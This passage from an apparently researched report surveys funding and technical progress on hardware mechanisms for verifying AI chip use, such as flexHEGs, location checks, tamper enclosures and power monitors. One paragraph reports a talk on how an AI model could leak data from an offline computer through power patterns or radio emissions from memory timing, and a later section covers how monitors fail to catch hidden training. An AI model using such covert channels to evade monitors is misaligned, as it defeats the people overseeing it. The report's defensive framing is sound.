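The enclosure's design is harder to make public. Manufacturers often rely partly on secrecy, and publishing the sensor layout would help an attacker plan how to bypass the sensors. States might therefore have to share the details only among their own experts, but these would include the people best able to break in.

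A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to check chips from design to production, finds that none gives enough protection by itself, and recommends combining several. Petrie and Aarne suggest using programmable chips for some of the logic, because their regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot.

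Inspectors could take chips at random and compare them with the published design. If every chip has a backdoor, inspecting one is enough, as long as the inspectors can recognise the backdoor. If someone has altered only a few chips for a particular customer, a random sample will probably miss them. The most thorough inspection methods also destroy the chip, so a chip that passes can't be used afterwards.

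The two sides may not agree on the result either. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum discussion, raises the case of a verifier who declares a chip malicious when it was never on the list for testing. It suggests doing the analysis in public, as in some election recounts. X-ray methods could avoid destroying the chip but are expensive. Whatever the method, inspectors would have to examine the chips before the enclosures are sealed, because a tamper-responsive enclosure cannot distinguish an inspector from an attacker.

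## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant round

When Dalrymple called for convincing flexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025, flexHEGs were still mostly a concept. In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises a small group of wealthy donors on their giving, set out to fund some of those prototypes. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype.

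### What the fund wanted

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for applications, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, covered only flexHEG research, which excluded projects such as stand-alone location checks. Applicants could work on the guarantee processor, the interlock, the tamper protection, the backup power supply or the whole device. They could also try to break the design or argue against its assumptions.

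The fund expected to give out $1–4 million. It extended the deadline to 6 October 2024 and hoped to award the grants by the end of the year. Charities in most countries could apply, but companies and individuals had to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. This ruled out Chinese and Taiwanese companies, which was awkward because rival states would have to trust the device.

The fund wanted to take components that were typically at technology readiness levels 2–4 up to levels 6–7, and to have documented prototypes within 12 months. Engineers use these levels to rate a technology's maturity, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in real use). At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, and at level 7 a prototype works in the kind of place where people will use it.

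Petrie and Aarne later estimated that the main missing pieces would take at least 52–92 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, even $4 million would pay for only 20 person-years.

The fund was willing to pay more for faster work, and could offer a bonus to a team that finished by an agreed date. Applicants had to say what would count as success, for example a working prototype with a video demonstration and all its software and schematics. By default, grantees had to publish their work under licences that let anyone reuse it, with exceptions for parts such as tamper sensors.

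The call also expressed Dalrymple's original hope that such chips would make registries, location checks and even human inspections unnecessary. In April 2025, the concept's designers gave up that hope for early versions. The grantees had therefore applied to build a more self-sufficient device than the designers soon thought possible.

### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF chooses grants with a method it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Recommenders study the applications, and the funders decide how far to follow each recommender. Four recommenders took part in this round, and two, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah, let the fund publish their names.

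1. Each recommender states how much each further dollar to each applicant would be worth. The first dollars usually score highest, because they pay for what the applicant needs most.
2. Each funder states in a similar way how much it values letting each recommender direct further dollars.
3. Software uses these scores to simulate many ways of dividing the money.
4. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their scores, and the funders can make final changes.

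A small invented example shows how one enthusiastic recommender can secure a grant. Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts three recommenders equally, so each of them directs $100,000. They score two applicants in points per dollar:

| Applicant | Recommender A | Recommender B | Recommender C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a new tamper sensor | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| University team with a processor design | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

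Under the S-Process, recommender A allocates $100,000 to the start-up, and B and C allocate a combined $200,000 to the university team. The start-up gets a third of the money even though B and C see little value in it. If the funder went by the recommenders' average valuation, the university team would get all the money.

Now suppose that $60,000 is enough for the start-up's first prototype, and that A's score for the start-up falls from 10 to 2 once it has received that amount. A's remaining $40,000 then goes to the university team, which A still scores at 5.

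This method suits a search for prototypes, since an unusual idea that one expert believes in may be worth more than a safe one that everyone mildly likes. But it also means a grant is not evidence that the four recommenders agreed. They can publicly disown a grant they object to, though none did in this round.

### Who got the grants

The funders expected to give $4.1 million, according to the results that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2024) published under the same title as the call. This was more than the round's earlier estimate. Tallinn's share was $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI and that Tallinn helped to found, supplied $1 million, and the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson supplied $0.4 million. FLI's *2024 Grants* page confirms that it took part.

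| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil (Security Layers Project) | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil (Standards Infrastructure Project) | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California (USC) | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
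| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) and University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $4,099,000 |

The three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, account for $3.03 million, or 74% of the total. The universities and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, account for 25.5%, and the Center for AI Safety for the remaining 0.5%. Earendil and Amodo together make up 63%, so the success of the round depends heavily on two firms.

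Tallinn funded only companies, FLI funded only universities and non-profits, and Borgeson funded every recipient. As a result, FLI provided about 94% of the money that the universities and Mila received in the round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2024 round distributed $19.86 million of Tallinn's money, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). The flexHEG round was about a fifth of that size, a large commitment to one unproven kind of device.

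The amounts are recommendations, and the fund warned that practical difficulties could stop some of the grants. The grants' stated purpose is "general support", except for Earendil's, which is for two named projects. The list leaves out the success conditions that applicants had to propose, so outsiders can't check the results against them.

### Amodo Design's work on network traffic

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has published the most detailed results. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to fingerprint everything that crosses one data-centre link. A verifier who held the fingerprints could catch an operator who later supplied false records of the traffic. The target speed was 400 gigabits per second, or 595 million packets per second if every packet were as small as the network allows.

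At that rate short fingerprints are useless, because two different packets will soon get the same one by chance. With *N* possible fingerprints, the first such collision comes on average after about

√(π × *N* / 2)

packets. A 64-bit fingerprint has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so a collision would occur after about 5.4 billion packets, or nine seconds. With 128 bits it would take about 1,200 years.

The engineers tested an ordinary server with a 32-core processor. Using two fast functions, SipHash and AES-GMAC, it kept up with traffic in packets of 1,500 bytes or more but lost some packets of 512 bytes or less. The result is encouraging for large transfers, for which data centres often use packets of up to 9,000 bytes. But an operator could try to overwhelm the recorder by sending small packets.

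They also tested Nvidia's BlueField-3, a programmable network card. Its encryption circuit levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second regardless of packet size, because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. The card's own processor cores could not reach 400 gigabits per second either.

This matters for flexHEGs because Petrie and Aarne proposed building the interlock into a card of this type. Nvidia advertises a mode that authenticates packets at the full 400 gigabits per second, but that mode gives the software only a pass-or-fail result for each packet, with no fingerprint to store. A flexHEG on such a card might still encrypt or block traffic at full speed, but keeping a complete record would need different hardware.

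A server on every link would take up too much space in a data centre with 10,000 or more links to monitor, so Amodo plans to try field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Amodo also has to decide which parts of each packet to hash, so that rerunning the work later produces the same fingerprints.

SipHash and AES-GMAC both use a secret key, and an owner who knew the key could look for ways to forge matching fingerprints. But in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, the owner needs the key to recompute the hashes and check that the verifier receives nothing else. The verifier could reveal each key after using it, but the owner would then discover a leak only after it had happened. BLAKE3, the only function in the traffic tests that needs no key, kept up with the traffic only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

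*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists two more pieces of work by Amodo. One compares devices for copying traffic from network cables. The other is an early test of memory wiping, in which a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine answers correctly, and too quickly to have fetched the data from elsewhere, it has no room left for a hidden model. Amodo is continuing the research and hiring more engineers.

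Amodo's recorder is useful progress on verification, but it isn't a flexHEG, because it would sit outside the AI chip and could not stop a forbidden computation. The hashing test used artificial traffic in a laboratory, which puts it at roughly readiness level 4, well short of the fund's target. Amodo doesn't mention the SFF grant in its account, so the grant may have funded something else.

### Earendil and TamperSec

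The fund recommended $1.34 million for Earendil's two projects, more than it recommended for anyone else. No public results from either project were easy to find by early December 2026, though this doesn't mean the work failed. The exception to the open-source rule may cover part of the Security Layers Project if that project involves tamper protection. The exception seems less likely to cover a project on standards, because engineers have to read a standard to follow it.

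TamperSec makes enclosures meant to detect physical attacks on AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents nanometre-scale changes to a chip. An attacker could use such changes to steal model weights or disable a governance mechanism. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits. According to jonathan h, the common gallium version can make edits as small as about 7 nanometres.

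The company was looking for an electronic engineer, an embedded systems engineer and someone to develop the business, which suggests that it was still building its core team. In June 2025, Jonathan Happel of TamperSec was scheduled to demonstrate a tamper-sensing mesh at a security meeting in San Francisco. By April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had cited TamperSec's enclosure as one proposed way to verify AI work. The citation shows that other researchers take the idea seriously, but its source is the company's website, so it is not evidence that the enclosure can withstand an attack.

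### The universities and non-profits

WPI was to receive two-thirds of its joint grant with UMass Amherst, or about $155,000. In a May 2025 talk, *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Fatemeh Ganji of WPI said that one team in a group of flexHEG builders is developing zero-knowledge proofs for AI chips.

In Ganji's example, a user claims to be sorting pictures of cats and dogs. The AI chip sends a secure processor a proof that it did that computation. A simple version requires many messages between the two processors, but the team wants to reduce these to one short message. Unlike the guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's plan, the secure processor would then not have to recompute samples of the work.

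Ganji accepted that cryptographic protection has high overhead but rejected the view that it cannot scale. The overheads that Xia and colleagues measured for fine-tuning are a reason to doubt that it can scale, though a small image classifier is a much easier case. Ganji had no demonstration in May 2025 but hoped to bring one to a later meeting.

The talk also cautioned that cryptography may not make enclosures unnecessary, because an attacker who fires a laser at a chip or measures its emissions may extract secrets even while the chip computes on encrypted data. Ganji thinks that the right cryptographic methods can stop these attacks too, though with trade-offs.

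The fund's list names no project for USC or Oregon State, which together received $783,000, or 19% of the round. Both universities have many researchers, so outsiders cannot easily tell which publications the grants supported. The $29,000 for Mila and the $22,000 for the Center for AI Safety are too small to pay for much hardware, and would more plausibly cover a few months of somebody's time.

### Tallinn's separate grants

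Tallinn also paid for flexHEG prototypes outside the round, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee. On this committee, Tallinn and two of the fund's advisers discuss possible grants with a few anonymous voters, who can approve or reject them. The committee looks for its own projects and doesn't take applications.

For 2024 its list includes $500,000 for the company Saturn Data and $200,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. It also includes two identical rows of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros. These separate grants total $900,000, or $800,000 if one of those rows is a duplicate. Together with the round, they amount to about $5 million. Tallinn supplied a little over 70% of that, so prototype work on flexHEGs depended heavily on one donor.

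*Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025) reports that Lagerros gave a talk in February 2025 for Ulyssean, a hardware security company, on how an AI model might get data out of a computer with no network connection. The model could vary the chip's power use in a pattern that someone outside can measure, or time its memory accesses so that the hardware emits radio signals. It is not clear whether Tallinn's grant paid for the research behind the talk.

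The radio attack would bypass a gateway that checks only the cables leaving a building. If software alone can turn a server into a transmitter, inspectors who search the racks for hidden radios will find nothing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for sensors that monitor for suspicious radio and sound signals. These sensors would have a better chance of detecting the attack.

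## Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals and other funders

Jaan Tallinn supplied most of the money for the 2024 flexHEG prototypes. A second source appeared in 2025, when Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, invited proposals for technical research on hardware-enabled mechanisms until 6 June. It expected to award $2–10 million, compared with about $4.1 million in the 2024 round, for five kinds of work:

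- designs and prototypes of individual mechanisms;
- enclosures that protect a mechanism from tampering and fit existing chips;
- adversarial testing, in which skilled attackers try to break a mechanism;
- a new research organisation to build flexHEGs;
- workshops and conferences.

Unlike the 2024 round, the 2025 call was open to teams with a stand-alone location check, and to individuals, companies, universities and non-profits from any country.

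### What Longview wanted people to build

Longview named four mechanisms as its top priorities for prototypes:

| Mechanism | What Longview hoped to fund |
|---|---|
| Location checks | A complete ping-based system for Nvidia chips, accurate to about 100–500 km and hard to spoof |
| Offline licensing | A working version of an existing or improved design, preferably on current Nvidia chips |
| Outbound bandwidth limiters | Tamper-resistant devices, and contests between teams that build limiters and teams that attack them |
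| Analogue sensors | Devices that use power, heat or electromagnetic emissions to estimate a chip's work or tell training from inference |

The plans for location checks were the most detailed because someone had already built a first prototype. That prototype relied on the server's CPU being trustworthy, so Longview wanted either the Nvidia hardware to sign replies itself or an encrypted channel between the GPU and the landmark server. Longview also suggested cutting the delay to less than 5 ms, which corresponds to 500 km in fibre, the least precise end of the range it wanted. It was still unclear how easily an attacker could extract the key and how far deliberate delays could distort the location estimate.

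Longview gave lower priority to workload attestation and to checks on the links between chips. It would fund surveys and position papers on hardware backdoors, but did not prioritise direct work on finding them.

Applicants had to decide how much hardware the enclosures would seal and how to cool and repair it. Longview was also willing to fund planning for a much larger programme on tamper resistance, of the kind the US defence research agency DARPA might run.

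The testing money could fund a dedicated team of attackers, a closed contest for vetted teams with enough time and equipment, or a contest open to anyone. Longview wanted the attackers to start with parts that many mechanisms share, such as the H100's secure boot and key storage. It was particularly interested in flaws in the silicon, which no update can fix. The tests also had to convince observers without technical training. An open contest seems the weakest choice for that purpose, since a device may survive only because nobody with an expensive laboratory took part.

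### A focused research organisation for flexHEGs

A focused research organisation (FRO) is an independent organisation that hires a full-time team for a few years to build one technology. The model suits projects that are too large for a university laboratory but have no obvious way of making enough money to attract investors.

FlexHEGs fit that description well. The guarantee processor, its firmware and its enclosure depend on one another, but the 2024 round divided the work among nine grants. Longview wanted the engineers to work together in one organisation and was looking for founders with industry experience in designing, manufacturing and securing hardware. It proposed a first grant of $2–10 million and hoped for working flexHEGs within two to three years.

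That grant would probably not have been enough. At $200,000 per person-year, it would pay for 10–50 person-years of work. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply 52–92, which would take 17–31 people three years. A $10 million grant would also have used Longview's entire expected budget for the call, leaving nothing for the other four kinds of work unless donors added more.

No announcement of such an organisation was easy to find by early December 2026. Someone may have founded one quietly, but even an organisation that started in mid-2025 and kept to Longview's schedule would have a working device no earlier than mid-2027, so it would almost certainly miss the target of large-scale deployment by 2027.

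### Criteria that favoured existing chips

Proposals had to apply to current hardware, specifically Nvidia's leading GPUs, and have the potential to work in clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Longview also wanted mechanisms deployable within one to five years, between about 2026 and 2030. It preferred firmware updates and add-on parts over mechanisms that required a new chip design.

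Longview has this preference because new chips spread slowly. Petrie's firmware licences would have had a much better chance under its criteria than Petrie's thousands of off-switches, which need new silicon. A flexHEG could qualify if its designers built it into a replaceable network card. However, mechanisms that can be deployed faster are less secure.

Applicants had to say which kind of adversary they were designing for. Longview thought verifiers could check ordinary companies without special hardware, and that nobody could reliably stop a state that didn't care about being caught, so it focused on covert adversaries. Proposals could rely on other safeguards, such as inspections, cameras and rules against moving chips, so an enclosure did not have to withstand every attack on its own.

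Privacy was another criterion. An export check, for example, should reveal which country a chip is in but not its exact location. Longview strongly favoured checks that run locally and designs that prevent side channels from leaking secrets. This preference is in tension with its interest in analogue sensors, because a sensor that recognises training from a chip's power use itself exploits a side channel. Longview's answer was that sensors should collect only what a particular policy requires. In practice, somebody would have to show that a power recording detailed enough to identify training doesn't also reveal anything valuable about the model.

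Longview strongly preferred applicants who would publish their code and hardware designs. It was still willing to support companies that planned to sell their technology, and would not take a share of the business in return.

### Four ways to influence a chip maker from outside

Nvidia has far more engineers and money than any of Longview's applicants, and only a chip maker can add a mechanism to its own chips at the factory. Longview therefore required applicants to name at least one of four routes by which their work could matter, with a concrete plan for getting industry to adopt it:

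1. **Build something usable soon.** This could be a commercial product, such as an enclosure that a company sells to chip makers.
2. **Show that the idea works.** A proof of concept might persuade chip makers, AI developers or policymakers even if nobody could sell it as it stands.
3. **Answer a technical question.** Amodo's measurements of how fast a network card can hash traffic are this kind of work, because they tell later designers which hardware will be too slow.
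4. **Write protocols for using the mechanisms in software.** A signed record from a chip is of little use until both sides agree on what it must contain and how to check it.

Location checks may be a success for the second route. Outside researchers got a rudimentary version working on the H100, and Nvidia later developed its own. But Congress was also threatening to require such checks, and there is no public evidence that the prototype influenced Nvidia's decision.

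The first route needs buyers, and few developers would buy a device that reports on them to a regulator unless a law or treaty required it.

### From 300 words to a decision

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of at most 300 words, which Longview recommended spending less than an hour on. They had to explain who they were and what they might work on, but did not need a finished plan. Longview aimed to reply within a month. It would then help promising applicants write a full proposal, and could introduce them to collaborators. It gave no feedback to those it turned down at this stage. Longview aimed to decide on each full proposal within three months of receiving it.

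This process makes it easy for a hardware engineer who has never worked on AI policy to apply. It also gives Longview's staff a lot of influence over the proposals, since they help shape the work they later judge. The call cited the workshop paper by O'Gara and colleagues. Aidan O'Gara is an AI programme officer at Longview, so the research agenda and the money came partly from the same person.

An applicant who sent an expression of interest on the last day should have had a reply by early July 2025. Even if they then took two months to write the full proposal, the decision would have been due by early December. Any one-year project funded through the call should therefore be finished or nearly finished by now.

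### Who received Longview's money?

By early December 2026, no list of awards from the call or statement by a recipient was easy to find. Outsiders therefore do not know the number, size or results of the grants.

Longview Philanthropy reported that in 2025 it directed more than $50 million, supported more than 50 projects, and had an AI team that "helped catalyze" hardware-enabled mechanisms as a field. This suggests that it funded some work in the field, but it could also have helped through workshops and introductions. If Longview awarded the full $10 million from its call for proposals, the call would account for up to a fifth of the year's total.

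The lack of public information is largely due to how Longview pays its grants. Its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, made six grants in 2025 from $1.5 million in donations. Longview's summary of these grants mentions US-China arms control talks and tests of AI models, but no hardware.

Awards from the call could instead have come from a private fund, which supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The call's deadline fell within that period. Longview offers the report on those grants only to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. It also arranges grants that donors pay through their own foundations or through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that need not name the donor publicly. An award from the call might therefore be listed under another name or not listed publicly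 at all.

Longview says it keeps the private funds' reports from the public so that it can support riskier or confidential projects. This secrecy is reasonable for a team designing tamper sensors, because attackers would like to know who is working on them. But it also makes it difficult for other funders to see which problems still need money, and nobody outside can judge whether the call succeeded.

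Published research does not settle the question either. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments with a current probe on an H200 closely match Longview's description of analogue sensors, but this is not evidence that Longview paid for them.

Longview later issued a *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, but there was no obvious sign of a second call on hardware.

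### Grants for policy research

Open Philanthropy, a large US funder now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for research on how governments could use these mechanisms. It recommended $154,801 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities to study AI governance "with a focus on hardware security features". This followed an earlier grant in March 2022.

In May 2025, Open Philanthropy also backed a project on export control enforcement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025). The institute, a US think tank, planned to study why the controls fail and to design an enforcement programme involving several government agencies. It did not publish the size of the grant. Work like this could help officials decide what to do after a chip fails a location check, but it does not fund the development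 of the check.

Coefficient Giving has also supported at least one researcher who wants to build a verification tool, though the grant of about $60,000 came from its career development programme and was not for building the tool. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, the researcher's fundraising page on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, describes a plan to prove facts about a training run, such as how many FLOP it used. Such proofs now require a lot of computation, and in an October 2026 review of the plan, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 questioned whether they can ever be efficient enough for frontier training. The review added that even a failed project could be useful if it showed where the limits are.

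### ARIA's later programmes

ARIA, which commissioned the flexHEG reports from Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues, has since put far more money into a related problem. Its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme aims to help AI agents deal with one another securely on behalf of their users. For example, an agent might have to negotiate a contract without revealing its user's private data.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) included a track that overlaps with the protection of AI chips. The track covered security that uses physical properties, including physically unclonable functions, tamper-resistant sensors and other trusted hardware. ARIA planned to give about £2–3 million to one research centre in this track, and might also fund smaller projects of about £100,000–300,000 each. At £3 million, the centre would get roughly as much as all nine grants in the 2024 flexHEG round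 combined.

ARIA confirmed in its *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* that hardware security research was eligible. A better tamper sensor from this track could be used in an enclosure for AI chips, but applicants had to justify their work by its value to AI agents. They also had to release their software under open licences unless ARIA granted an exception.

According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the agency has already funded a first set of projects and now reviews proposals every quarter. It is also building an "Arena", where agents will complete tasks while others try to make them break their security rules. One of its partners is Amodo Design, the company with the largest single grant in the 2024 round. ARIA had planned to open the Arena in 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

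ARIA also gives "opportunity seeds", initial grants of up to £500,000 for speculative research. The list in ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* includes "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham. ARIA lists the project among mathematical approaches to verifying and controlling AI systems, so despite its title it may well be about proving that a neural network behaves safely on a given chip. That would not help an inspector find out what a data centre has been computing.

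A later round of seeds covers "tamper-evident quantum materials" and simpler tools for designing cryptographic hardware, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. None of these early ideas is likely to reach a data centre within Longview's five years.

### Money for the underlying security technology

Other funders support some of the components that hardware-enabled mechanisms use, usually for different reasons. The *Request for Proposals* from the Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, offers grants of about $10,000 to more than $300,000, out of a total of $4.5–5.5 million a year. Eligible work includes trusted execution, secure boot, tamper-proof logs and hardware attestation. The institute wants these for computing that communities or individuals can run outside centralised control, so it might not welcome a proposal for a chip that needs a regulator's licence. The four past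 projects it gives as examples include tests of AI hacking skills and a database of security incidents, but no work on chips. It says it is changing the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

Two programmes run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sound relevant, but neither is specifically for hardware. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per grant and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government, for research on keeping AI systems safe and controllable. The AISI Challenge Fund offers £50,000–200,000 for work on the institute's priority research areas. The institute's trial of confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined is closer to hardware-enabled verification.

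Three US government bodies have funded technology that a verifier could borrow:

- The Defense Department's GUARD project aims to produce a prototype of a secure GPU from mature commercial technology, as the Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes. The small, low-power module is for troops in the field, where an enemy could capture the equipment, and for commercial use.
- The National Science Foundation awarded $3.8 million to a team that NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, leads with Stanford and the City University of New York. The team is building open-source tools for designing chips that speed up privacy-preserving computation.
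- The National Security Agency provided $722,322 for the University of Kansas' *Predicable and Scalable Remote Attestation*, a project on checking the state of distant computers, which began in the 2023 fiscal year.

GUARD is probably the most useful of these for tamper protection, because its designers have to expect an attacker who physically has the chip. But a verifier would need the chip to resist tampering by its owner, and a rival state would want to inspect a design that the Pentagon might prefer to keep secret.

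The New York team's work is relevant to zero-knowledge proofs. The team describes current cryptographic computing as thousands of times too slow for everyday use, and Xia and colleagues measured a similar overhead for fine-tuning. Faster chips could reduce that overhead, although the grant is not for AI verification.

Industry also pays for a little university research. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), a Linux Foundation project, awarded $91,000 in academic grants in July 2026, which would pay for less than half a person-year at the $200,000 rate. One of the funded projects, Deko, lets people verify which inputs and rules produced a dataset. A verifier could use something similar to check a developer's claims about training data.

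### A testbed in a European research institute

As of early December 2026, no EU grant specifically for checking AI chips was easy to find. However, Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute. It does not give the institute's name, the project's cost or the source of the project's funding.

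Lucid will add verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, while the institute keeps using them for ordinary work. The equipment has to check where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded. A small computer that starts before the server will check the server's firmware and sign its power readings. A programmable network card will record and limit traffic. Another device will compare this evidence with the operator's signed description of the job.

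The institute's own experts will try to defeat the system by replacing firmware, faking power readings, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see their test plan in advance, and before testing both sides will agree on how to publish the results, including failures. These rules matter because Lucid develops verification technology and would benefit from a good result.

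One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. A measurement of 10²⁶ FLOP could then reflect a true value between about 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁶, so a developer could slightly exceed a legal limit without clear proof of a violation. The estimate would still be accurate enough to expose a run of twice the permitted size.

The arrangement closely resembles the adversarial testing that Longview wanted to fund, though Lucid mentions no connection. Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000, and that the system cannot detect work on chips the operator has not declared.

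## How ready the mechanisms are and what the grants left uncovered

A test on 16 GPUs provides little evidence about whether a mechanism could support a treaty. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, on a four-step scale based on technology readiness levels. The steps are "currently deployable" (levels 7–9), "near-term" (levels 4–6, which need more engineering but no new research), "requires R&D" (levels 2–3) and "speculative" (level 1).

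Ansari worked from published literature, rated the most advanced public version of each mechanism, and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. No panel of engineers checked the results. Companies and intelligence agencies may have secret work that is more advanced.

Eight of the 20 mechanisms reach the top readiness step in at least a basic version, but six are administrative: cloud billing records, customs data, physical inspections, cloud companies' power to refuse customers, export controls and reporting rules. The other two, workload classification and power monitoring, take readings from hardware, but Ansari considers them deployable only with cooperative users or for rough estimates.

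By early December 2026, the main mechanisms stood roughly as follows:

| Mechanism | What it can verify | Whom the verifier must trust | Existing chips? | Ansari's rating | Readiness now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Roughly where a chip's key is | Chip maker, landmark operators | Yes | Near-term | Deployable with cooperative owners, near-term against evasion |
| Offline licence in firmware | That a chip has permission to run | Chip maker, licence issuer | Probably | Requires R&D | Same |
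| Off-switches in the silicon | That a chip has permission to run | Chip maker, factory, licence issuer | No | Requires R&D | Same |
| Data-link limits in network equipment | How much data groups of chips exchange | Inspectors, equipment makers | Yes | Near-term | Near-term, but less useful |
| Data-link limits in the chip | Which chips share fast links | Chip maker | No | Speculative | Same |
| Workload classifiers and power sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Whoever controls the readings | Yes | Deployable or near-term | Same, with better evidence |
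| Confidential computing | Which software a chip loaded | Chip maker | H100 and later | Requires R&D | Near-term for testing finished models |
| Rerunning training records | How a model got its weights | A shared cluster, the chips' logs | Yes, with new firmware | Requires R&D | Same |
| On-chip FLOP counting | How much a chip computed | Chip maker | Partly | Requires R&D | Same |
| FlexHEG | Rules that the parties choose later | Makers of the processor and enclosure | Partly | Requires R&D | Same |
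| Recording data-centre traffic | Whether declared work matches the traffic | No shared processor | Yes | Not rated | Laboratory tests of parts |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on site | Inspectors | Yes | Deployable | Same |

### Ratings that need updating

Location checks are the furthest along, since Nvidia's software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways of checking chip exports and rate only pinging as both highly effective and non-invasive. Verifiers may not have to build every landmark (a server at a known location) themselves. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how to narrow down where a cloud GPU could be by timing signals to public measurement networks. Of the 169 probes that answered, one replied too fast for its registered location, and the method discarded it.

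Location checks could also be introduced before flexHEGs are ready. Petrie and colleagues point out that a check only needs a device that can reliably prove its identity.

Ansari found no systematic tests of workload classification against users who disguise their training, and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari have since tested disguises, as have Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson measured false alarms on 0.6% of text-generation samples and 0.1% of idle-chip samples.

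Kimpson also found that an honest mistake in setup can stop the monitor from detecting hidden training. The verifier records declared work twice, first to set the monitor's baseline for normal activity and then to set its alarm level. When the first recording left out idling and the second included it, the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 hidden training episodes. Testing the monitor on known training would reveal this mistake, because the miscalibrated monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. These are laboratory results on one chip, so "near-term" still seems right for a version that has to catch cheats.

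Ansari gave confidential computing a low rating partly because of the single-GPU limit, which matters much less since Blackwell. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes using confidential computing for private safety audits, in which each participant checks the chip's signed report for itself. They must all still trust the manufacturer, which is good enough for a company and its auditor but not for rival states.

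Limits on data links have become less useful as decentralised training has extended to larger models. Ansari already doubted the limits' long-term value, citing decentralised training of models with up to 10 billion parameters. The Covenant project has since trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way.

### What a treaty needs most

Ansari's main finding, that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature, is only partly true on Ansari's own ratings. Ansari rates at least nine of the 20 mechanisms as well suited to a treaty. Five of them are immature: on-chip FLOP counting, proof of training, flexHEGs, hardware off-switches, and a scheme in which several states must sign before a training run can start. Governments could use at least basic versions of the other four now or fairly soon: power monitoring, chip registries, physical inspections and controls on chip-making equipment.

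With those four, a treaty body can learn how many chips a state has declared, where they are and roughly how heavily they are used, but not whether a data centre trained a permitted model or a forbidden one. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology, so verification would depend much less on new hardware if a state let inspectors study its code and rerun its work. The mechanisms' immaturity matters most when states refuse that access, which seems likely for military projects. The finding is therefore more a warning about treaties that must protect secrets than about treaties in general.

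### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long it would take for chips with a built-in flexHEG to replace those without one in frontier development. Chip makers would need 1–4 years to change all the leading designs, and the new chips would need another 2.7–3.9 years to displace the old:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the fastest

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the slowest

The estimated development time starts when chip makers begin serious work on a built-in flexHEG. Even if they had begun in April 2025, when the estimate was published, they could not have finished before December 2028, so only a retrofit or a firmware update could have met the 2027 target.

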